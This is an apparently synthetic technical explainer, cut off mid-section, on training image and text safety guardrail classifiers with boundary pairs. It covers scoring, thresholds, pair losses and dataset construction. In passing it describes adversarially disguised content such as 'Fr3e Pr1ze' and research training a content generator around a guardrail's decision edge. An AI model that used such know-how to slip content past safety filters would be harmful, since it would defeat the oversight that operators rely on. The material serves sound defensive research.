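# Boundary-Pair Training for Safety Classifiers

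## Guardrail classifiers and the rules they enforce

Boundary-pair training is a method for training safety classifiers, the models that decide whether to pass or block content under a written set of rules. The classifier trains on pairs of cases that differ in one decisive respect and have opposite correct answers. An extra term in the training objective penalises the model unless it scores the case it should block clearly above the case it should pass. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version called BP-Adapt for image classifiers whose rules change. The method is appealing because retraining a classifier every time its rules change is slow and expensive. Whether it works depends on how these classifiers reach a decision.

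### What a guardrail does

Such a classifier is usually called a guardrail, and the written rules it enforces are its policy. A guardrail runs alongside a separate system that chats or completes tasks, or alongside a platform where people post things, and returns pass or block.

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the AI-testing company Artificial Analysis in partnership with NVIDIA, describes two positions for guardrails around an AI system. An input guard screens the user's request before the main model receives it, which stops some attacks early and saves the cost of running the main model. An output guard screens the reply and can catch cases that the input guard cannot, such as an innocent request to an image generator that produces an inappropriate picture. Some products use both guards and some only one. Image guardrails also screen uploads,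 which need not involve an AI system.

Screening a request and screening a reply are somewhat different jobs, because users mostly ask for information and AI systems mostly supply it. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, handled both with one model by changing the wording of the instruction. Timing is an extra problem for replies, because a streamed answer has already reached the user by the time it is complete. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, therefore reruns a small guardrail after each sentence and cuts the answer off once the probability of harm reaches a set level.

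### From a language model to a block score

Most recent guardrails are language models, or vision-language models if they handle images. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers turn one into a guardrail by training it to give a verdict as the first token after its input. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the input is an instruction, followed by the policy and then the content.

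Guardrail classifiers use different words for their verdicts. Llama Guard prints "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the categories of violation. Song and colleagues' guardrail prints "false" for a pass, or "true" and a category number for a block, so the first token gives the verdict.

The printed word hides a number, which is more useful than the word. Before it prints anything, the model computes a raw score $z$ for each candidate token. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) gives the standard way of turning the two that matter, $z_{\text{block}}$ for the blocking word and $z_{\text{pass}}$ for the passing word, into a probability $s$. Only the gap between them counts:

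$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{block}} - z_{\text{pass}})}}$$

This is the block score, which is about 0.73 if the raw scores are 2 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe". Other guardrails use small variations on the formula. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), an image guardrail, compares the likelihoods of "Yes" and "No" and adds constants that soften the result. *Granite Guardian* (2024) separately adds up the probabilities of all spellings of "Yes" and all spellings of "No" among the most likely tokens, so that capitalization doesn't distort the score. Na's guardrail computes the probability directly from the model's internal representation of the request, the reply and the image, without generating a token.

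The operator sets a threshold that turns the score into a decision. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 blocks the case that scored 0.73, but raising the threshold to 0.8 lets it through without any change to the model. Operators generally choose the threshold using labelled examples held out of training. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a filter for prompts in Bangla, refuses a prompt when the unsafe score reaches 0.43, with 0.35 as an alternative for operators who want to catch more unsafe prompts. Below the refusal threshold, it sends a prompt to review if no label has a probability above 0.55. *PGuard* (2026) has separate thresholds for queries and responses, and for inputs with and without images.

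### Two kinds of error, and how to count them

A guardrail fails when it blocks content that the policy allows (a false block) or passes content that the policy forbids (a missed violation). Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

Suppose a platform receives 1,000 posts, of which 100 break the rules. The guardrail blocks 120 posts, and 80 of those are violations. It has therefore wrongly blocked 40 posts and missed 20 violations.

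| Measure | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | blocked posts that deserved it | 80 of 120, or 67% |
| Recall | violations that the guardrail caught | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 73% |
| Accuracy | all correct decisions | 940 of 1,000, or 94% |

Accuracy looks high here, but a guardrail that passed every post would reach 90% and catch no violations. This problem also arises in practice. Only about 7% of the prompts are toxic in ToxicChat, a public test set of real user prompts that Artificial Analysis used. F1 avoids the problem by leaving out the posts that the guardrail correctly let through. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average is, so a guardrail can't get a high F1 from recall alone when violations are rare.

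Lowering the threshold so that the guardrail blocks 160 posts and catches 90 violations raises recall to 90%, but reduces precision to 56% and F1 to 69%. This is probably worse for a social network, because 70 posts are now wrongly blocked, but it may well be better for a child-safety tool. Artificial Analysis draws the same contrast between consumer products, where false blocks drive people away, and clinical or child-safety tools, where a single miss can be unacceptable. F1 weighs precision and recall equally whatever the product, and a single F1 figure doesn't show which kind of error a guardrail tends to make.

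### How a guardrail learns its labels

Developers usually build a guardrail by taking an existing model and applying supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on inputs paired with their correct answers. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Their dataset of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses was small for the field, and they used three quarters of it for training.

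The training loss is nearly always cross-entropy. For content $x$, a policy $P$ and a correct answer $y$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x, P)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with its current weights $\theta$, assigns to the correct answer. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.30, so confident mistakes cost the most. Training adjusts the weights to bring down the average loss over all the examples.

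Each example contributes to that average separately, without being compared with other examples, and the formula doesn't include the reason an answer is correct. If the word "bomb" separates the violations from the harmless posts in the training data, a model can achieve a low loss by reacting to that word.

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) revealed three requests about credit cards to several guardrails piece by piece and tracked the probability of "unsafe". The phrase "credit card details" largely determined the verdict, and moving it elsewhere in the request could reverse the decision. The example shows that the loss permits this fault, but not how common it is, because they were arguing for a rival training objective and chose the requests as illustrations.

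### Fixed rules and rules supplied at run time

The formula above includes the policy $P$, but for a long time most guardrails did not take the policy as input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which people label thousands of examples under a policy and the classifier learns from the labels without receiving the policy. It has to infer the rules from what the blocked examples have in common. The resulting taxonomy, a fixed list of forbidden categories, exists only in the model's weights. Such classifiers are fast and cheap to run, and they can be very accurate, but developers have to gather new labels and retrain them if the policy changes.

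The alternative is a policy-conditioned guardrail, which takes the current policy as part of its input. Llama Guard was an early step in this direction. Inan and colleagues trained it on six categories of harm but put the categories and their descriptions in the prompt, where a user could replace them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models go further by accepting any policy a developer writes and reasoning through it before classifying content.

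That flexibility has drawbacks. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its models, which are also slow and expensive to run on all content. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, the larger model scores an F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI's own 2022 moderation set and 79.3% on ToxicChat, two to three points above the general-purpose model it is based on. For its own products, OpenAI uses small classifiers to select content for a larger, slower model to examine. *PGuard* supports a similar arrangement.

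The correct verdict on an image can depend on the site's policy. A textbook anatomical drawing with visible genitals is ordinary content on a medical reference site, but most operators of a site for young children would want it removed. Song and colleagues wrote policies for almost exactly these two settings. Their medical policy blocks exposed genitals unless the image has a medical or educational purpose, while their family-safe policy blocks them without exception. A guardrail that gives each image a single verdict must therefore be wrong about the drawing on one of the two sites.

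A policy-conditioned guardrail at least has the information it needs to get both right. However, the model may not use the policy in its input, and existing guardrails often lose accuracy on policies that were not in their training data.

### The decision edge

Cases with block scores near 0 or 1 are easy under any sensible threshold. The decision edge is the set of cases with scores close to the threshold, and errors are likely to cluster there for two reasons.

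One reason is that, if the scores are calibrated probabilities, half of the cases that score 0.5 are violations, so the guardrail will get about half of them wrong whether it blocks or passes them all. Among cases that score 0.95, only one block in twenty is a mistake. The other reason is that slightly different wording, or content a little unlike the training data, may shift a score by a few hundredths, which changes the guardrail's decision only if the score was already close to the threshold.

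Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, turned this into a training method for the model that generates the content the guardrail checks. Developers often train this generator to avoid being blocked. Ball and Haupt argue that this pushes its answers to just below the threshold, where the guardrail is least reliable. In their formal argument, $U_1(t)$ is the value of blocking an answer with block score $t$, and $U_0(t)$ is the value of passing it. They assume that $U_1$ never falls as $t$ rises, that $U_0$ never rises, and that the operator has put the threshold where the two are equal. A system that always takes the better option then has value $\max\{U_0(t), U_1(t)\}$, which is lowest at the threshold.

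Their method, Boundary Guidance, accordingly gives the generator a reward of

$$R = u + |t - 0.5|$$

where $u$ is a separate measure of how useful the answer is. The second term grows as the score moves away from the threshold in *either* direction. An answer that is plainly harmful earns it too, on the grounds that the guardrail will easily catch it.

Ball and Haupt tried this on four generators with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using Llama Guard 2 as the guardrail and GPT-4.1 as the judge of the combined system. Average harm scores fell for all four, and the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.19 to 0.04. Helpfulness rose significantly for two of the models and did not change significantly for the other two. These results are encouraging, but they come from a single training run per setting and rely on an AI judge. In a variant without the usefulness term, using a weaker classifier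 instead of Llama Guard 2 still reduced harm but made the answers much less helpful.

The lay summary of *Don't Walk the Line* says filters make the most mistakes at the edge. The experiment supports this indirectly, because it measured the whole system after the generator had learned to avoid the edge, not the guardrail's error rate at each score.

Other evidence suggests that many errors lie elsewhere. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with 90 to 100% confidence, which their accuracy did not justify. Lek and colleagues report an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 14 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, a newer model, and about 9 for their own. Models like these can give a block score of 0.98 to a case that is a close call under the policy. Ball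 and Haupt acknowledge that if a guardrail is confidently wrong about some type of harm, their method of rewarding confident scores could produce more of it.

Only someone who controls the generator can avoid borderline cases, because a platform that screens uploads has to handle whatever people post. Rewriting a policy also changes which cases are borderline. For example, the general social-media policy of Song and colleagues clearly allows a photograph of someone in a bikini, but their family-safe policy blocks it.

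In these situations, the guardrail itself has to get better at close calls. Boundary-pair training is meant to achieve this by training the guardrail on matched cases with opposite answers. The open questions are whether this makes the guardrail more accurate on close calls and whether the guardrail stays accurate on them after someone rewrites the policy.

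## What a boundary pair is and how pairs are built

Let $y(x, P)$ be the correct decision for content $x$ under policy $P$, with 1 for block and 0 for pass. A boundary pair is two cases, $(x^+, P^+)$ and $(x^-, P^-)$, that differ in one decisive respect and have opposite correct answers:

$$y(x^+, P^+) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad y(x^-, P^-) = 0$$

A difference is decisive if undoing it alone would give both cases the same correct answer. The cases may also differ in ways that don't affect the answer, but the fewer of these the better, because a guardrail could base its answer on any of them instead of the decisive one.

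Boundary pairs come in two main kinds. A policy pair keeps the content and changes the policy, so $x^+ = x^-$. An example is the anatomical drawing that a medical site allows and a children's site removes. A content pair keeps the policy and changes the content as little as possible, so $P^+ = P^-$. Under a policy that bans weapons, a photograph of a man holding a rifle would form a content pair with an edited copy in which he holds an umbrella.

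Policy pairs detect guardrails that ignore the policy, and content pairs detect those that use the policy but miss the decisive detail in the image.

BP-Adapt trains on policy pairs. Content pairs have a longer history. Research on text has used them under names such as counterfactually augmented data and contrast sets, and *SafetyPairs* (2025) more recently used them for images. The two kinds also combine well. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) turned unsafe images into safe ones by editing only the regions that broke a rule. It used five policies, so its dataset can test a change of content and a change of rules together.

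### Boundary pairs and their lookalikes

Several other kinds of training data look similar but teach something else.

| Data | What differs | Correct answers | What the guardrail should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy pair | the policy | opposite | change its decision |
| Content pair | one decisive detail of the content | opposite | change its decision |
| Paraphrase pair | the wording | the same | keep its decision |
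| Adversarial example | a disguise added to the content | the same | keep its decision |
| Lone hard example | nothing, as it has no partner | only one | decide correctly |

A paraphrase pair states the same policy or message in two ways. Song and colleagues wrote rephrasings of their training policies so that the guardrail would have to read a policy rather than memorise its wording.

An adversarial example is content that someone has altered to fool the guardrail. For example, a spammer might write "Fr3e Pr1ze", which still violates a policy against scams because the message is the same. The alteration can be as small as the edit in a content pair, but unlike that edit, it leaves the correct answer unchanged. A guardrail needs to respond to edits that change the correct answer and ignore those that don't, and training on boundary pairs alone could plausibly make it too sensitive to small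 changes.

A single hard example may be as close to the edge of a policy as either example in a boundary pair. Ordinary cross-entropy training can use it, but a pair loss can't, because a pair loss compares the scores of two examples.

### Slogans and scams

Song and colleagues' rules for text in images include a good example of a policy pair. Their "neutral environment" policy, for games and corporate tools, blocks political slogans but allows scam text. Their "political news" policy, for sites whose purpose is political content, allows that content but blocks scam text. Both policies block hate speech, profanity and sexual advertising.

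| Text on the poster | Neutral environment | Political news |
|---|---|---|
| A party slogan | block | pass |
| "Free Prize" | pass | block |
| A slogan and "Free Prize" | block | block |
| "Sale" | pass | pass |

The slogan poster and the "Free Prize" poster each form a policy pair, and their labels flip in opposite directions. If the posters are identical apart from their text, each column also contains a content pair, so the four cases form four boundary pairs.

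Neither policy is stricter overall, because each blocks an image that the other allows. A guardrail therefore has to match what is in the image to the particular clause that covers it. It can't classify both images correctly if it only rates how risky an image looks and how strict a policy sounds, with a block score that rises with both ratings. Only the neutral policy should block the slogan, so the guardrail would have to rate that policy as stricter than the news policy. But only the news policy should block the scam, which would require the opposite rating, whatever the threshold.

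Other combinations of policies still allow the shortcut. Song and colleagues also wrote a policy for a children's educational platform. It blocks everything the political news policy blocks, plus advertising and political content, so in every policy pair made from these two, the children's policy is the one that blocks. A guardrail could get all such pairs right by learning to associate children's sites with blocking.

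Song and colleagues wrote two new policies in each of seven risk categories for building training pairs. In three of the categories (nudity, violence and regulated goods), each policy blocks something that the other allows. For example, a museum archive's policy allows a classical nude but blocks a bikini, while a dating app's does the reverse. In the other four, one policy blocks everything that the other does and more. Other combinations of policies may partly make up for this, because Song and colleagues count 27 policies in their training pairs, not 14. They don't explain where the other 13 come from.

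### How PolicyShiftBench produces its pairs

Song and colleagues built the PolicyShiftBench dataset to train and test their guardrail. The dataset's pipeline first determines what an image shows, then whether a policy allows it.

The pipeline starts from attributes, which are yes-or-no facts about an image, such as whether it contains a legible licence plate or someone smoking. The 53 attributes span seven categories, including brands and copyright, cultural and religious sensitivity, privacy, and text in images. Most attributes are triggers, meaning that a policy might block an image because of them. The others are exemptions, such as a medical or news context, which cancel a trigger under some policies. For instance, a journalism policy blocks real graphic violence unless the image is a news or historical record.

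Three vision-language models answer all 53 questions about every image. They receive a definition of each attribute but not the policies, and they don't decide whether to block anything. The majority answer to each question is recorded.

For 8,973 images, this produced 475,569 recorded values, and the three models agreed on 97.5% of them. This is limited evidence that the values are correct, because most of the questions are easy for most images, such as whether a photograph of a beach contains a syringe, passport or swastika. The models split on the other 11,882 values, about 1.3 per image, and these probably fall mostly on the borderline content that makes good pairs. Agreement also doesn't rule out mistakes that all three models share.

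If an attribute has no majority, the pipeline counts it as false. Whether this makes a block more or less likely depends on the attribute, though Song and colleagues call the rule conservative. Counting a trigger as false usually makes a block less likely, while counting an exemption as false makes one more likely. However, one policy, for a bank's identity checks, blocks every image that does *not* show an identity document or bank card, so counting a card as false under that policy leads to a block. The rule has had no effect so far, because every attribute in the current data has a majority.

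Each policy has a description in English and a short logical rule that a computer can run on the attributes. The rule for the neutral environment policy is "block if the text contains hate speech, or profanity, or political content, or sexual advertising". Once the attributes exist, labelling all the images under a new policy requires only a new rule, so policy pairs take little extra work to build. Anyone who doubts a label can also look up which attribute caused it.

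**Bundles.** A real platform enforces many rules at once, so each prompt contains seven active policies, one from each category. The correct answer is to block if any of the seven blocks. For an image $x$ and a bundle of policies $\mathcal{B}$, this is

$$y(x, \mathcal{B}) = \max_{c} f_{c}(x)$$

where $f_c(x)$ is 1 if the active policy in category $c$ blocks the image and 0 if it doesn't. The maximum is 1 as soon as a single policy blocks, which is how a logical OR works.

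The pipeline favours images whose overall answer flips when the policy for one category changes. The test set has 2,000 cases built from 265 images. Each image appears with 7.55 different prompts on average, and 262 of the images appear with both answers. Half of the cases use 16 policies that also appear in the first stage of training, and the other half use 12 held-out policies. Training and test images don't overlap.

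For BP-Adapt, Song and colleagues kept only matched groups, in which the same image and category appear once with a policy that blocks it and once with a policy that passes it. This left 1,908 groups, or 3,816 training rows, from 1,242 images. Violence has 594 groups and privacy has 417, while regulated goods has only 52 and cultural sensitivity 84. But cultural sensitivity is the largest category in the held-out half of the test set, with 255 of the 1,000 cases.

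Song and colleagues had internal reviewers check the test set in two ways. Reviewers who saw the image and the policies but not the official label agreed with that label 88% of the time on the familiar policies and 90% on the held-out ones. Reviewers who also saw the label judged 95% of the items in both halves "qualified", meaning that the image and the policy text reasonably supported the label.

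The second figure comes from a more lenient test, because accepting a given answer is easier than arriving at it independently. Song and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of the task, since people can easily miss a small clause. That is plausible, but some of the gap could also come from examples with more than one defensible label. Both figures are for the test set. Song and colleagues give no equivalent figures for the 1,908 training groups, which went through the same automatic pipeline.

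### The cost of editing images

Content pairs take more work to build because someone has to make a new image and then check it. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few papers to report how many edits pass the check. Its aim was to teach models to pick which of two similar images supports a given answer to a question, not to train a guardrail, but this requires the same kind of pair.

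For natural photographs, GPT-5.4 proposed a small change that would alter the answer, and an image-editing model made the change. GPT-5.4 then inspected the result. It rejected images with visible signs of editing, such as blur, warped shapes, implausible lighting or floating objects, and edits that restyled the whole picture or changed areas outside the relevant region. The researchers reviewed the cases GPT-5.4 marked as uncertain. About 700 of 2,000 candidates passed.

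At that rate, matching BP-Adapt's 1,908 pairs would take roughly 5,450 edits, each inspected individually. The rate would vary with the editing model and the strictness of the check, and it doesn't measure how many of the pairs that pass are sound. *SafetyPairs* includes a similar check because image-editing models often fail to follow instructions.

Editing is even harder for charts and geometry problems, where changing one number can make the rest of the figure inconsistent. Xu and colleagues instead searched existing collections for pairs of very similar images with different answers to the same question. They kept 6,300 pairs from more than 200,000 candidates, or about 3%. Searching avoids the traces that editing leaves, but the two images are likely to differ in more than one way.

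### Boundary cases without partners

Developers can also generate hard cases one at a time instead of in pairs. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) describes a method that needs only a written policy and a few unlabelled examples, and that includes an unusually careful way of checking labels. Their company, Plurai, has made the code public.

A language model first lists the dimensions along which cases under the policy could vary, then lists specific variations within each. For a rule about users who repeat the same message three times, one variation was to swap a word for its antonym, so that two messages look alike but mean opposite things. The generator receives one variation and a target label, which the program picks at random, and writes a case as close to the edge of the policy as possible.

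The generator often gets the label wrong, so every case goes through a debate. An advocate argues for the target label and never changes its position. Two judges, one instructed to be lenient and the other strict, assess the case separately. They have up to two rounds to agree on the target label. If they don't, the generator receives their objections and rewrites the case. The program discards cases that still fail after a set number of attempts.

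In one published example, the policy forbids disclosing the GPS locations of individual employees, and the generator had to write a conversation that complies with it. Instead, it wrote one in which a customer-service agent lists the exact coordinates of three named technicians, and both judges rejected the "compliant" label. In the rewritten version, the agent refuses to share the technicians' locations and gives the coordinates of two service centres.

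The rejected draft and its replacement are almost a content pair, because the customer asks the same questions under the same policy and the correct answers are opposite. BARRED keeps only the replacement, but a developer who wanted pairs could probably recover some from the discarded drafts.

Mazza and Levi generated 1,000 cases for each of four tasks and used them to fine-tune small models. The table gives percentage accuracy on the test examples that didn't come from the generator. The last task is to recognise whether a text contains health advice.

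| Model | Repeated messages | Employee locations | Following a plan format | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52 | 70 | 52 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1-nano trained with BARRED | 96 | 87 | 93 | 89 |
| GPT-5-mini | 94 | 87 | 92 | 73 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89 | 77 | 87 | 75 |

The improvement over the untrained model is large, but Mazza and Levi overstate their results when they say their models consistently outperform leading proprietary models. GPT-5-mini, which generated the training data, ties with the best fine-tuned model on employee locations and is only one or two points behind on two other tasks. With 112 to 200 examples in each test set, that gap is two or three examples.

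The ablations are stronger evidence for the checking. A fine-tuned model reached 85% accuracy on human-labelled examples with the debate, and 58% without any checking or rewriting. When a single model criticised and revised its own cases, accuracy was 53%. Labels therefore seem to be the weak point of generated boundary cases. More than 30% of 1,350 debates about the plan task involved some disagreement, either between the judges or with the target label. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose with the number of variations, quickly at first and then more slowly.

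However, the debate may produce clean labels partly by making the cases easier. In the antonym example, the judges couldn't agree whether three questions about the same bet counted as repetition. The rewrite replaces one of them with an unrelated question, so nobody could count three repetitions. In a health advice example, the judges disagreed over a description of conjunctivitis symptoms, and the rewrite leaves the symptoms out. Two examples don't establish a pattern, but a rule that requires agreement will favour cases that are easy to agree on. The judges also run on the same model as the generator, so they may miss the same problems.

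A matched pair could reduce this problem, because it shows where the boundary is even when neither case is especially difficult. Someone still has to check that each pair satisfies the definition, and some don't.

### Pairs that fail the definition

Suppose a poster contains a slogan and a swear word, and the neutral environment policy is in force. An editor removes both, and the correct answer changes from block to pass. Restoring either one would change the answer back to block, so the two versions have two decisive differences and aren't a boundary pair. A guardrail trained on them could learn about the swear word and nothing about slogans. Adding two intermediate versions, each with one of the violations, fixes this because each forms a boundary pair with the clean poster.

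Conversely, an editor can make two changes when either would have been enough. The medical policy, for example, blocks exposed genitals outside a medical or educational context. If an editor clothes a nude figure and also turns the picture into a labelled anatomical chart, undoing just one of those changes leaves the answer at pass, so neither is decisive.

Policy pairs can pass this test even when the policies differ in more than one clause. The neutral environment policy and the political news policy differ in two clauses, as well as in name and stated purpose. For a poster that contains only a slogan, the clause about scams is irrelevant, so the clause about politics is the only decisive difference. A classifier could still use the name or purpose as a shortcut, though.

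The definition assumes that the policy determines a correct answer, but a policy can be too vague to do so. Song and colleagues' dating-app policy blocks exposed genitals but also lists artistic content as allowed, so it's unclear whether the app should block a classical nude painting. The executable rule has no exemption for art, so the pipeline labels the painting as a block, and the museum policy would supply the matching pass. However, someone reading the policy text could reasonably pass the painting under both policies.

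Applying the rule by computer therefore makes labels consistent, but it can't guarantee that they follow from the text. This ambiguity is easy to fix by stating a condition. The policy for lingerie shops, for example, also allows artistic content, but only if nothing else in the image breaks the rules. When no such fix is available, it is safest to leave the case out.

**A second policy that also blocks.** In a bundle, a change of policy may flip the decision in its own category without changing the overall answer. Take a slogan poster that also shows a legible brand logo, in a bundle whose brand policy bans logos:

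| Active text policy | Text decision | Brand decision | Overall answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral environment | block | block | block |
| Political news | pass | block | block |

The overall answer is the same both times, so this isn't a boundary pair. Training on it as one would penalise the guardrail for correctly blocking the logo. The passing half of a policy pair must pass all seven policies. Ideally, only the policy in question blocks the other half, because otherwise the guardrail can block the image correctly for an unrelated reason.

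**Visible editing traces.** *SafetyPairs* edits images only from unsafe to safe, which avoids generating harmful images but means that every edited image is a pass and every original is a block. A guardrail could separate the two perfectly by detecting signs of editing, without learning anything about safety.

Such a pair meets the definition, because it contains the decisive difference and the traces don't affect the correct answer, but it is still poor training data. Checks like those of Xu and colleagues remove the obvious cases but can miss regularities that a neural network detects and a reviewer doesn't. Another remedy would be to make harmless edits to some of the unsafe images too, so that traces appear on both sides. Policy pairs don't have this problem, because both halves use the same image.

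### Why wrong labels do more damage in pairs

A single labeling mistake in a boundary pair can push two scores in the wrong direction, whereas a wrong label on an ordinary training example pushes only one.

Suppose a guardrail correctly gives one case a block score of 0.8 and its partner a score of 0.3, and the pair loss requires the case labelled "block" to score at least 0.2 higher than the other. With the right labels, the gap is 0.5, so there is no penalty. If the labels are swapped, the gap counts as −0.5, which is 0.7 short of the requirement. Training then lowers the score that should be high and raises the score that should be low.

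A single mistake can reverse a pair when one judgement determines both labels, as when an annotator decides which of two images breaks the rule. The same can happen when both labels depend on one attribute. Song and colleagues' social-media policy blocks identity cards, while their policy for identity checks blocks everything else. If the annotating models fail to detect the card in a photograph, both labels are wrong and the pair is reversed.

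If labeling errors are independent, a full reversal is rare. With 5% of labels wrong, both labels are wrong in only 0.25% of pairs, but exactly one is wrong in 9.5%, almost twice the error rate for single examples. When only one label is wrong, the two cases have the same correct label, but the loss still pushes their scores apart, so the guardrail learns to rely on an irrelevant difference between them.

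How pipelines select pairs can make this considerably worse. Suppose 200 of 10,000 images contain scam text, and the annotating models find 190 of these but wrongly report scam text in 49 of the other 9,800 images. The models are right about 99.4% of the images. A pipeline then builds policy pairs from one policy that blocks scams and an otherwise identical one that allows them. Only the 239 images with reported scam text produce a pair, and 49 of those pairs, or 21%, are false. The training data therefore includes every false alarm but none of the 10 scams that the models missed.

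These numbers are invented, and Song and colleagues' real error rate is probably lower, since 95% of the test items passed their audit. But the example shows that a high rate of agreement across all attributes is weak evidence that the pairs are good. A reviewer could check the pairs efficiently by looking at only the 239 images that produced one, rather than all 10,000.

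## Pairwise losses and what they add to ordinary label training

A developer with a clean set of boundary pairs could shuffle the individual examples and train with cross-entropy, ignoring the pairing. BP-Adapt keeps the two halves of each pair together and adds a loss term that compares their scores. Whether this term is useful depends partly on what cross-entropy already does with the same examples.

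### The four terms of BP-Adapt

BP-Adapt is the second of two training stages. In the first, Song and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model on 3,000 examples with ordinary cross-entropy. They randomised the order and numbering of the policies in each prompt so that the model couldn't learn to look for a rule in a fixed place. The second stage starts from that model and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BP}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_l \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda_p \mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} + \lambda_w \mathcal{L}_{\text{cat}}$$

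where the three $\lambda$ weights control how much each added term counts.

The cross-entropy term trains the whole answer, so part of the loss on a block case comes from the category number, which doesn't affect the verdict. The label term focuses on the verdict by pushing the score of the correct first word above the score of the wrong one, separately for each prompt. A typical label loss is $\max(0, k - [z_{\text{correct}} - z_{\text{wrong}}])$, where $k$ is the required lead. The category term applies only to block cases and gives extra weight to the number of the violated category. It helps the guardrail name the right rule but doesn't help separate the pair.

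The remaining term is the pair loss. If $s^+$ is the block score of the case that should be blocked and $s^-$ is the block score of its partner, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \max(0,\; m - [s^+ - s^-])$$

The loss is zero once the block case leads by the margin $m$. Below that, it equals the shortfall.

The arithmetic is easiest with raw scores, $s = z_{\text{block}} - z_{\text{pass}}$, where a threshold of 0 corresponds to 0.5 on the probability. The table uses this threshold and a margin of 1, and its last column sums the cross-entropy on the two verdicts.

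| Score of block case | Score of pass case | Decisions | Pair loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | both blocked | 0 | 1.33 |
| −1 | −4 | both passed | 0 | 1.33 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | both correct | 0.5 | 1.15 |
| 2 | −2 | both correct | 0 | 0.25 |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | both wrong | 1.5 | 1.65 |

In the first row, the guardrail wrongly blocks the pass case, yet the pair loss is zero because the two scores are 3 apart, which exceeds the margin of 1. In the third row, both decisions are correct, but the loss is 0.5 because the scores are only 0.5 apart. Pushing that pair further apart is reasonable, since a slight change in wording could flip either decision.

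The pair loss therefore controls the order of the two scores and the distance between them, but not where they lie relative to the threshold. Adding 10 to both scores wouldn't change the loss. Moving the threshold after training corrects the errors only if all the pairs are off in the same direction by similar amounts. The pair in the first row needs a threshold between 1 and 4, while the pair in the second row needs one between −4 and −1. A guardrail trained on both pairs could reach a pair loss of zero even though no single threshold classifies all four cases correctly.

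Song and colleagues write that the pair loss directly optimises the margin their evaluation measures. This is slightly too strong, because their evaluation gives credit for a pair only if both decisions are correct, and the first two rows would earn no credit. The cross-entropy and label terms have to put the scores on the correct sides of the threshold.

### Which features each loss changes

The gradient of a loss shows which weights training will change, and in which direction. It is easy to calculate when the score is a weighted sum of features. The last layer of a language model roughly works this way, although training also changes the features that reach it.

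Let $c$ stand for the features that both halves of a pair share, and $d^+$ and $d^-$ for the features that differ. The scores are

$$s^+ = w_c \cdot c + w_d \cdot d^+ \qquad s^- = w_c \cdot c + w_d \cdot d^-$$

In a policy pair, the shared features describe the image and the six policies that stay the same. In a content pair, they describe the policy and everything the editor did not change.

When the gap is smaller than the margin, the gradients of the pair loss are

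$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}}{\partial w_c} = -c + c = 0 \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}}{\partial w_d} = -(d^+ - d^-)$$

The shared features cancel, so the pair loss can change only the weights on whatever differs. For cross-entropy, with $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ as the probability of a block, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}}{\partial w_c} = \left[\sigma(s^+) + \sigma(s^-) - 1\right] c \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}}{\partial w_d} = -\left[1 - \sigma(s^+)\right] d^+ + \sigma(s^-)\, d^-$$

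Exactly one of the two cases should be blocked, so the two block probabilities should add up to 1. The first bracket is their sum minus 1. For scores of 4 and 1, it is 0.98 + 0.73 − 1 = 0.71, and training lowers both scores by reducing the contribution of the shared features. For scores of 0.3 and −0.2, it is 0.02, so that contribution hardly changes.

This difference matters most for a guardrail that ignores its policy, because such a guardrail gives both halves of a policy pair nearly the same score. Suppose the scores are 4 and 3.5. The two halves share nine features, each with a value of 1, and a tenth feature is +1 under the blocking policy and −1 under the passing one. The table shows one training step with a learning rate of 0.1.

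| | Block case | Pass case | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| After a step with cross-entropy | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| After a step with the pair loss | 4.2 | 3.3 | 0.9 |

Cross-entropy mostly makes the guardrail more lenient about this image under *both* policies, because the two cases share nine of their ten features. The pair loss changes only how the policy affects the score, but it stops after one more step, with scores of 4.4 and 3.1 and both cases still blocked. Cross-entropy continues, and after five steps the scores are 1.2 and −0.2, so both decisions are correct and the gap between the scores is above 1.

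In this toy example, training with cross-entropy alone reaches the right answer, but training with the pair loss alone never does. Training with both would probably reach it faster than cross-entropy alone.

### Why some pairs must flip the other way

The toy example's score is the sum of a part that depends on the image and a part that depends on the policy. This limits it as a model of a guardrail because, as the slogan and scam posters showed, such a score can't get every case right. The pair loss lets us calculate how badly it fails.

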